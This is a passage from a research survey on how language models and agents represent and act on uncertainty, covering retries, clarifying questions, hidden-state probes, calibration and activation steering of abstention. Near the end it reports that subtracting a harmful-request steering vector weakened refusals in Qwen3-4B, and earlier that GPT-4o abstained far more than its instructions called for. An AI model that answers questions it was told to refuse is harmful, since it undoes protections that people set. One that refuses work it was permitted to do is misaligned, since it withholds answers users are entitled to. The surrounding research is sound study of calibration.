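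Sun tested a simple case of missing information with Granite 4 Micro, a small open-weight model that had to create a calendar event from a request. The event needed a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees, and some requests left out one or more of these. A system that only retried after a failure never succeeded when details were missing, while one that checked for missing details and asked the user for them succeeded in every run.

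But a failed attempt can give the agent new information. In another of Sun's experiments, the agent had to find a particular person among a few candidates. When only one untried candidate remained after a failure, the system that simply retried always succeeded, because it eventually ran out of wrong candidates.

A failed attempt can also make the next one worse if it stays in the model's context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this mathematically and proves that, under its assumptions, clearing the context before retrying reduces the number of attempts needed. An agent may also already retry well enough on its own. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) added limited automatic retries to a coding agent whose tools failed temporarily. When Git, the version-control tool, failed, the agent solved 52 of 102 tasks with the added retries and 53 without. When the sandbox where it ran code failed, it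 solved 46 with them and 49 without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The unmodified agent had already recovered from every sandbox failure, so the added retries could not improve its recovery rate there.

Retries are riskier when an action changes something outside the model. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry pays again (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026). Developers often prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request, but the agent still has to reuse the right key. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the instructions called a second, irrelevant key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6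 models reused the right key every time.

### Matching the response to the source of doubt

If the value of an action depends on what it can add, an agent needs to know why it is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. Shi and colleagues argue for this but do not test it. The following mapping combines their proposal with the argument about retries:

| Source of doubt | Response | What the response adds | Status |
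|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous intent | Ask the user | The user's meaning | Tested |
| Missing evidence | Search or query a database | The missing facts | Tested |
| Unstable choice | Sample again and select | Different attempts | Tested separately |
| Committed error | Check against an outside source | Evidence independent of the model's belief | Proposal |

The most direct test of the first two rows is Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* Their system, PROUR, generates K possible readings of what the user wants and estimates a distribution p_k over the agent's next actions under each. If p̄ is the average of these distributions, the total entropy splits into two parts:

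H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

The part in brackets measures how much the next action varies across the readings. If it is high, PROUR asks the user. The other part measures the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. If only that part is high, PROUR consults tools and policies without changing anything. If both are low, the agent acts.

Suppose an agent is certain to search for the country of Georgia under one reading of a request and for the US state under another. The total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it comes from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask the user. Now suppose a customer clearly wants to get rid of an order, but the agent is evenly split between canceling it and arranging a return because it doesn't know whether the order has shipped. The total entropy is again 0.69, but the agent can find out which action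 is right by querying a database.

On simulated retail and airline customer-service tasks, PROUR succeeded 28.17% of the time on average with Qwen3-8B as the agent, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. Because the system includes a separately trained model that writes the questions, the gain does not measure the effect of the routing rule alone. PROUR also estimates uncertainty from sampled readings and actions, so the result does not show that hidden states can distinguish the two sources of uncertainty. In an analysis of 19,022 steps from such tasks, 89.1% of the information needs concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the user's wishes, so an agent that asked the user whenever it was uncertain would usually be asking the wrong source.

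Models seem prone to misidentifying why they are uncertain. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents 650 cases in which a model lacked documents, faced an ambiguous request, or could not answer despite having the right documents. The matching responses were, respectively, to search, to ask the user, and to reason at greater length. Six models, including GPT-4o, identified the right source of uncertainty in 41% to 55% of cases, while always blaming ambiguity would have scored 38%. GPT-4o recognized 76% of the ambiguous cases but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those beyond its ability. In one example, the user wanted a yoga class in New York but the search results covered London, and a model might ask whether the user meant London when it should search again. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

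Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that even when a request is ambiguous, an agent should act if one action suits every plausible reading. It should ask only if each reading is feasible but no single action suits them all. If no action can satisfy the request, the agent should propose the least disruptive permitted change to its constraints. They found that models often intervened instead of acting when an acceptable action was already available. In principle, PROUR's formula correctly handles the case where one action suits every reading, because readings that lead to the same action do not disagree.

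Choosing the right response can also be harder for a model than diagnosing the problem. In a third experiment by Sun, Granite had to decide whether to retrieve more passages or stop searching. When it made this decision in a single step, it found the answer less than 15% of the time on questions where the answer appeared only in later passages. In 64% of those failures, it stated that the answer was absent but stopped anyway. When Granite only judged whether the passages were sufficient and a fixed rule decided whether to continue, the success rate rose above 85%.

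For unstable choices, Mohamadi and colleagues took a model trained to abstain and asked it again whenever it abstained, which raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. The last row of the table has the least support, because none of these experiments identifies committed errors and sends them to an outside check. Models' low rate of recognizing the limits of their ability suggests that they may not flag such errors themselves.

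### Uncertainty over a whole run

An agent can often reduce its uncertainty before it commits. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ = 9 points, and the agent is 70% sure of its answer. Answering immediately would average 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, and abstaining would score 0. If a lookup would make the agent 97% sure but subtract 0.1 from its score, answering after the lookup would average 0.97 − 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is better than either.

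Oh and colleagues define an agent's uncertainty both for each turn and for the whole run. The total for a run is a sum:

U(run) = u_0 + Σ_i (a_i + o_i)

Here u_0 is the uncertainty of the task and the user's opening request. Turn i adds a_i, the uncertainty of the agent's action given everything so far, and o_i, the uncertainty of what the agent gets back. If the measure is entropy, this sum is the standard chain rule for a sequence of events. For a single question, the total is the ambiguity of the question plus the uncertainty of the answer, and most earlier research measured only the second term. Oh and colleagues want the total to be lower, on average, for runs that earn a higher reward.

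The formula has a drawback for that purpose because it measures how unpredictable the whole conversation was, while the next decision depends on the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, which contributes 0.69 to the total. The agent asks which one the user meant, and the reply adds another 0.69 because either answer was equally likely. The total has doubled to 1.39, even though the agent now knows what to do.

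Oh and colleagues recognize that interaction can reduce uncertainty, and in an appendix they propose a gate that lets some turns subtract from the total. If an action gathers information from a user or tool and is well grounded in the facts so far, the gate subtracts the information gained about the original request. All other turns, including private reasoning and changes to a database, add uncertainty as before. In the example, the user's reply would bring the total back to 0. They did not test the gate, which depends on a classifier to sort the actions correctly. It may also be too optimistic about lookups. Average information gain is never negative, but a lookup can reveal that the only suitable flight is full and leave the agent less sure what to do.

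Their experiments show that ignoring these differences works poorly. When they averaged action uncertainty over simulated customer-service runs, successes and failures looked similar. In telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than successful ones. They also list an unsolved problem for any rule based on spread. An agent may be undecided between two actions because it lacks knowledge or because both would work.

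The value of a check depends partly on when it happens, because early mistakes carry into later steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of a fatal error, the run succeeds only about 67% of the time. An early error also wastes the work that follows it. If the final failure is a loss of 100 and each wasted step adds 5, an error at the first of 20 steps leads to a total loss of 195, and the threshold for the check described earlier falls from 0.0625 to 0.032. Later steps may expose the error anyway, for example when a search returns pages about the wrong Georgia. An early check is therefore most valuable before an action the agent cannot undo, or when nothing later in the run is likely to reveal the mistake.

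## What probes find on single questions

The decision rules above require an estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. Most of the evidence that hidden states can provide this estimate comes from single questions, where a model gives one answer and researchers mark it right or wrong. Agents face more complicated situations, but single questions make it easy to collect thousands of labeled examples and to compare hidden states with token probabilities.

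### From true statements to answer spread

According to *STEP* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's hidden-layer activations to predict whether a statement was true in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) credits them with introducing probes as a way to measure a language model's uncertainty.

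Such probes can depend heavily on the wording and subject of the statements. A probe that separates "Paris is the capital of France" from "Rome is the capital of France" may fail once the sentences contain "not". *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) cites an explanation from Bürger and colleagues that truth occupies a two-dimensional space in the hidden states, so a probe that uses a single direction is not enough. It also cites Bao and colleagues, who found more consistent directions in more capable models. But Eusebi and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Azizian and colleagues that the directions for different tasks were largely orthogonal, which means a probe trained on one task could be useless on another.

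Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, changed the training target to whether a model's answers to a question would vary in meaning. Once trained, their probes let a developer estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. For each training question, they had the model answer once with greedy decoding and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated the semantic entropy and labeled it high or low. They chose the cutoff that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.9, the cutoff would fall between 0.1 and 1.5. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the labels from the hidden states.

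Kossen and colleagues tested five models, from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B, on four sets of questions. Probes on the hidden state at the end of a short answer distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. They suggest that the last layers are mainly involved in predicting the next token, which in a long answer often has more to do with grammar than with meaning. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse. A developer could use these probes to decline a question without generating an answer.

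Some of the highest scores come from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions on which a probe can do well by recognizing the type of question. Many are yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to differ. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

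Kossen and colleagues then used the same probes to predict wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were right or wrong. On questions from the training datasets, the two kinds of probe had average AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. On datasets that neither kind had been trained on, the probes trained on spread scored 0.022 to 0.105 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

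The probes did not beat the methods that sample ten extra answers, though. One of those methods averages token log-probabilities over the samples, so the advantage of hidden states here was that they needed less computation, not that they predicted better than token probabilities can. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) later narrowed the difference in computation by estimating semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, which would cut ten samples to about six.

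### Why the training target matters

A probe for answer spread needs no answer key, because its labels come from the model's own sampled answers. Kossen and colleagues also argue that spread is a property of the model, so the hidden states should encode it more directly than whether an answer matches outside facts. Their results are consistent with this argument, since the spread probes predicted spread much better than the probes trained on errors predicted errors.

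The disadvantage is that a committed error has low spread. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| Repeated samples | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 60 | 15 |
| Differ in meaning | 10 | 15 |

A perfect probe for spread flags the 25 questions on which the samples differ, which include 15 of the 30 errors. Its AUROC for errors is 0.68. Among the 75 questions with consistent answers, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. More training data cannot change this, because the training labels mark all 75 as low-risk. An imperfect probe might flag some errors among these 75 by accident, but training would reduce this.

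A probe trained on errors could do better, because its labels mark the 15 committed errors as wrong, but only if the hidden states for those errors differ from those for the 60 right answers. Training it requires an answer key. Kossen and colleagues also warn that it may learn features of the training data, such as subjects on which the model often fails, that don't carry over to other questions.

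A very small sample suggests that committed errors, which a model repeats when sampled again, aren't rare. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and sampled three more answers to each. All three agreed with the original answer on four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Such errors don't always come from missing knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, describe cases in which a model reliably answers a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt.

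Meyer and colleagues also found that predicting correctness better than answer spread does not always require hidden states. Agreement among sampled answers predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, while the confidence the models stated with their answers reached 0.956 and 0.937. However, stated confidence was sensitive to wording. Asking about the same answers with equivalent prompts moved it across the 0.8 decision threshold in 4% to 9% of cases.

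*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether probes can detect errors that a model makes consistently. Wang asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B numerical questions about company filings and sampled eight answers to each. On FinQA, one of the two question sets, when all eight answers agreed, they were wrong 15% to 23% of the time. Among these unanimous answers, linear probes distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77. The best signals from the models' outputs, which included token probabilities and a true-or-false question about the answer, reached 0.55 to 0.63.

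Here the hidden states provided information that token probabilities did not. But a model can produce eight matching samples while still giving other answers some probability. An answer with a probability of 0.9 will appear in all eight samples about 43% of the time. The probe may therefore detect some of this remaining spread, as well as errors that the model would repeat however often it was sampled. It may also have learned which kinds of financial question the model tends to get wrong, which a classifier that read only the question might learn too.

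### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when its training target is accuracy. They used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions that the models answered without writing out any reasoning. This let them calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities of the options:

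accuracy = p(correct option)
consistency = 1 − H(p) / ln M

Here H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88, so this is a committed error.

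The researchers trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. They added a linear probe at the end of the network and a small set of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, inside it. Unlike with an ordinary probe, training can change the hidden states that the probe reads. The model could no longer answer questions with the adapters active, so a developer would have to run it twice, once for the answer and once for the estimate.

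The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems. The researchers held out whole topics for testing. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the models trained on subjects such as law and physics and were tested on history, philosophy and computer science. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit, which is close to the additions, subtractions and longer multiplications in the training data.

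Before training, the confidence that the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared how closely the trained confidence followed accuracy and how closely it followed consistency. A positive difference in the table means that it was closer to accuracy:

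| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics from the same set | −0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All sets | −0.13 |

On the four-option arithmetic test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The reverse was true on the medical test, where the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence on many medical questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option. Its real accuracy on those questions was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing.

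The same pattern appeared for individual questions. Trained confidence tended to be closer to accuracy on familiar questions and closer to consistency on unfamiliar ones, where familiarity means a test question's similarity to the 100 most similar training questions. During training, confidence also approached consistency first. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not extend to the test topics.

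Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect its own consistency on any question, but has to learn how well it does on particular topics to predict its accuracy. A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so the two may look the same in its hidden states. This would explain why Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained on the spread of a model's answers transferred better than probes trained on accuracy. It is also compatible with Wang's result if FinQA's test questions resemble its training questions, which is likely because they all concern numbers in company filings.

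The study compared trained confidence with stated confidence, but not with token probabilities. Consistency is a function of those probabilities, and a developer can calculate it without any training. So on questions unlike the training data, the models had mostly learned to reproduce a number that was already available. They had learned something more on questions close to the training data, though possibly only which kinds of question they get wrong.

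The researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network, to test whether consistency had been easy to learn only because the probe was next to the output. The average correlation with accuracy on the test questions fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence followed consistency as closely as before on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, but in arithmetic the advantage of accuracy over consistency almost disappeared. Information about how consistently the model answers is therefore present well before the last layer.

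### Commitment during reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its uncertainty can change along the way. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning goes wrong in two ways. The model either settles early on a wrong approach (committed failure) or never settles on any approach (persistent uncertainty). They used only token probabilities, so their method also works on models whose internals are not public, but their results provide no evidence about hidden states.

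They measured the uncertainty at every token in five ways, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first T tokens, with T ranging from 128 to 2,048, and trained a classifier to predict failure from these ten numbers. They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if it finds most failures with few false alarms. A classifier that guessed at random would have a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate.

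The question is whether the first part of the reasoning predicts failure better than the whole:

Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(whole text)

If Δ is positive for some early window, meaning that window predicts better than the whole text, Thoria and colleagues classify the failures as committed and call the best T the commitment point. If no early window predicts better, they classify the failures as persistent uncertainty. For Qwen3.5-2B on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best window was 512 tokens, and by 1,024 tokens the prediction was worse than with the whole text.

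They analyzed 23 combinations of model and question set in mathematics, science and programming, and classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. The pooled Δ for the commitment points was only 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). This is probably too high, because they chose the best of several windows in each case. They also report that Δ was positive in all 14 committed cases, but this follows from the classification, so it is not independent support.

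The commitment point describes a model's results on a whole set of questions, not when the model settled on its answer in any one run. Early warning signs of a committed failure also do not prove that the model would give the same wrong answer again. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 samples per question on the science set. Disagreement among the samples predicted failure much better than token-level uncertainty did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.42. This held for all three models, including the one whose failures they had classified as committed. If most of that model's errors had been the same in every sample, disagreement should have predicted failure poorly.

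Adding the token-level signals to agreement raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 for the model with committed failures and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two with persistent uncertainty. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the smallest was for the model with committed failures, which the theory predicts should benefit most from the added signals. The signals were more useful for saving computation. For the model with committed failures, a developer could skip repeated sampling on the 30% of questions with the lowest uncertainty and still catch nearly all the failures.

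*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) locates the segment where the reasoning first goes wrong and finds a sharp rise in token entropy there. Entropy also stays higher in later invalid segments than in valid ones. A brief spike could explain why a short window sometimes works best, since averaging over a long text would dilute it. But the continued uncertainty does not fit a simple picture in which the model commits to a mistake and then proceeds confidently.

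### Reading changes across layers

Most probes use the hidden state at a single layer. Eusebi and colleagues measured the path by which a model arrives at it. Each layer contains a component called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which adds a vector m_ℓ to the running hidden state. The researchers recorded these vectors at the last token of the question and added them up layer by layer, so that s_ℓ = m_1 + … + m_ℓ. They then described the shape of the path with eleven features per layer, two of which are numerically identical. Two examples are

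curvature = 1 − cos(m_{ℓ−1}, m_ℓ)
coherence = ‖s_ℓ‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

If two successive updates have the same length and direction, the curvature is 0 and the coherence is 1. If the second exactly reverses the first, the curvature is 2 and the coherence is 0. A linear probe received these features for every layer, both alone and multiplied by the model's softmax probability for its chosen option.

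Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. They ranked the answers from most to least confident and averaged the error rate over every possible cutoff. This average is called AURC, and lower is better. For example, with two right and two wrong answers, ranking the right ones first gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, for an AURC of 20.8 out of 100. Ranking the wrong ones first gives 79.2.

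The probe had a lower AURC than the softmax probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. The size of the gain varied enormously:

| Model and questions | Softmax probability | Path features and softmax | All hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, academic subjects | 50.5 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, document summaries | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, academic subjects | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
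| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The gains were largest where the softmax probability worked poorly and small or absent where it already worked well. The last column shows the results for a larger classifier that took the hidden states of all layers directly as input. It did much better than the path features on the summaries, so they discard useful information. The main advantage of the path features is that a researcher can see what the probe relies on.

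This comparison is a more direct test than most of what hidden states add, because the probe's inputs also included the softmax probability. Eusebi and colleagues also tested the path features alone, which still beat the softmax probability in 35 of the 45 cases. But unlike the softmax score, the probe was trained on labeled errors, so a classifier trained on the probabilities of all four options might close part of the gap. It could learn, for example, that a model which favors option A is often wrong when it chooses A.

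The shape of the path is also not consistently related to error. In one pair of answers from Qwen2.5-14B, both with a softmax probability of about 0.97, the wrong answer's path had turned toward its final direction in the first third of the network and the right answer's had not, which looks like premature commitment. But on document summaries, the same model was less likely to be wrong when its path aligned with the final direction by the middle layers. Eusebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and task. When they tested probes on a new question set, only some still beat the softmax probability.

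### Misleading context as a test case

An agent reads search results, documents and its own earlier outputs, any of which may be wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how a false passage affects a model's confidence. They took 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite their supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times each with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one.

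When given the false passage, the models answered many questions wrong in nearly all 15 samples. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with the false one. On these questions, the uncertainty scores clustered more tightly at low values in all three models. The scores should have risen if the models had detected the conflict between the passage and their own knowledge.

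The uncertainty score is computed from the model's raw token scores (logits) before they are converted into probabilities, and higher logits count as more evidence. Adding 10 to every logit would lower the measured uncertainty without changing any probability, so the score is not quite the same as confidence. In the published example, though, the top token's logit and probability both rose. Asked for the US president with no passage, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Joe" a logit of 30.62, which was 4.75 above the next token. After a passage that said "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave the first piece of "Oliver" a logit of 45.28, which was 13.24 above the next token.

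Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, and describe hidden states as a way around misleading confidence. But the probe results they report come from three ordinary question sets, without false passages. The table gives the AUROC of the best of three output-level signals, followed by that of a probe on hidden states averaged over selected tokens:

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
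|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | 0.597, 0.734 | 0.774, 0.765 | 0.757, 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642, 0.761 | 0.774, 0.786 | 0.664, 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.790, 0.733 | 0.806, 0.818 | 0.791, 0.786 |

On TriviaQA, hidden states added almost nothing to the average token log-probability. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Log-probabilities alone scored below 0.6 there for every model. Even there, a measure based on Gemma's raw token scores did better than the probe.

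This study therefore does not test whether hidden states can reveal an error caused by a false passage. A probe trained on answer spread would probably miss many such errors. The probe that Kossen and colleagues tested lowered its estimate when a correct passage made the model's answers more consistent, and a false passage with the same effect should lower it too. A probe trained on errors could do better if its training data included false passages. The test would have to compare wrong answers that follow a false passage with right answers that follow a correct one, at equal token probabilities. Otherwise the probe might detect only that the model had received a passage.

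## Changing hidden states to test whether models use their uncertainty

To find out whether a model acts on the uncertainty in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states and see whether the model then behaves differently. Probes alone cannot show this. If the model already acts on its uncertainty, giving it an option to abstain or a better instruction may be enough. Otherwise, developers need a separate program to read the signal and trigger a check.

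### How activation steering works

The usual method is activation steering. To change a model's confidence, a researcher runs the model on some questions where its confidence is high and others where it is low, and saves the hidden state at the same layer and token position each time. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

v = mean(h | high confidence) − mean(h | low confidence)

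The researcher then gives the model new questions and, as it processes each one, replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

The later layers continue from h′, and the model's weights stay the same. A positive α should make the model act as if it were more confident, and a negative α as if it were less confident. If h has a length of 100 and the researcher scales v to 3% of that length, α = 2 moves the hidden state by 6.

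A large enough change to the hidden states in any direction can disrupt a model, so a change in behavior is weak evidence by itself. A sound experiment therefore repeats the test with random vectors of the same length, and checks that the model still writes coherent text and performs well on other tasks. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports that random vectors had no effect on abstention in Qwen3-4B. But steering in the early layers often made the text break down, for example into repetition, so the paper leaves those layers out of its analysis.

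The two sets of questions should also differ only in the property of interest, because v captures every average difference between them. Itai and colleagues made pairs of questions such as "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" and the same question without the year, which is ambiguous because several films have that title. Vectors from such pairs changed abstention more than vectors from unrelated sets of questions did.

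### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* is the most detailed test of whether models act on their confidence. The researchers gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases.

In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer and could not abstain. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after dividing the model's scores by a constant τ and converting them into probabilities. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which corrects overconfidence. They fitted τ on 1,000 other questions and got 4.1 for GPT-4o. For example, if there were two options with scores of 8.2 and 4.1, dividing by this τ would lower the probability of the first from 0.98 to 0.73. In a separate run, they showed each model its own answer and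 asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its calibrated confidence from phase 1 predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or question content. But confidence explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention (a pseudo-R² of 0.11).

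Phase 3 was the intervention, which the researchers could run only on Gemma because it required access to hidden states. They ranked questions that Gemma had answered correctly by the margin

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining)

and subtracted the average hidden state of 25 low-margin questions from that of 25 high-margin ones. They scaled the resulting vector to 3% of the typical length of the hidden state, multiplied it by up to 2 in either direction, and tested it on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, on average across layers 30 to 40.

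In phase 4, the researchers prompted the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often when its phase 1 confidence was high, and the two effects were about equally strong. It was much more cautious than instructed. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one.

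Stated and calibrated confidence were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other, in all four models and in both phases 2 and 4. A linear readout of Gemma's hidden states just before it answered explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% in stated confidence. The same hidden states were much weaker predictors of whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.59). The information they contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). So Gemma seems to have abstained because its confidence was low, rather than because it had a better internal record of which answers were wrong.

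### Doubt or a general tendency to refuse?

Another possible explanation for the steering result is that the vector made Gemma more or less willing to answer without changing any representation of doubt. This is plausible because the margin used to build the vector includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The vector therefore points partly from "abstain" toward "answer". The main text reports no test with random vectors, but such a test could not rule out this explanation, because a random vector would not normally contain a tendency to answer.

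The researchers addressed the issue with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible pathways. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the first pathway by the change in the margin m. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. A general push toward answering would also raise m, so the analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

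The abstention rate alone can't separate them either. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. In this invented example, an intervention either makes it more inclined to abstain or erases its information about which answers are doubtful:

| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Total abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 30 |
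| More inclined to abstain | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60 |
| Doubt erased | 12 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 30 |

Erasing the representation of doubt from a model's hidden states doesn't change how often the model abstains, but it no longer abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden states on every question instead makes the model more or less cautious overall, whether the vector represents doubt or a tendency to refuse.

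Gemma's results fit this pattern. Steering raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering did not change which answer Gemma preferred, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. Both explanations predict that a less cautious model will answer more questions with somewhat lower accuracy.

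*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the study's lead author, suggests that abstention depends partly on a model's readiness to commit to an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. They later saw their own answers and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

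Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden states, taken immediately after it had answered and before it was given any option to abstain. One predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity −0.01, where 0 is a right angle). A probe trained on the model's own decisions to abstain is therefore a poor choice for catching errors, because it could predict those decisions very well and still be bad at identifying wrong answers.

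Kumaran also made one steering vector from stated confidence and one from calibrated confidence, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering with either remainder changed how often Gemma 4 abstained in a test on 200 questions. In behavioral data from the models that answered without reasoning, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The part specific to token probabilities predicted both abstention and correctness. So abstention seems to depend on a signal that reflects the evidence for an answer and on a separate readiness to commit. The steering test covered only one model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar to separate cleanly.

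Itai and colleagues tested whether steering changes only a general tendency to refuse, using vectors for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests. If it did, each vector should change all three kinds of refusal. The vectors for fictional entities and harmful requests did. Subtracting the harmful-request vector, for example, made Qwen3-4B invent an actress for a fictional film role that it had previously said it did not recognize. In some layers, adding the vectors also made the model abstain on questions it should have answered. But the ambiguity vector changed abstention on fictional entities and barely affected refusals of harmful requests, which a single tendency to refuse would not explain.

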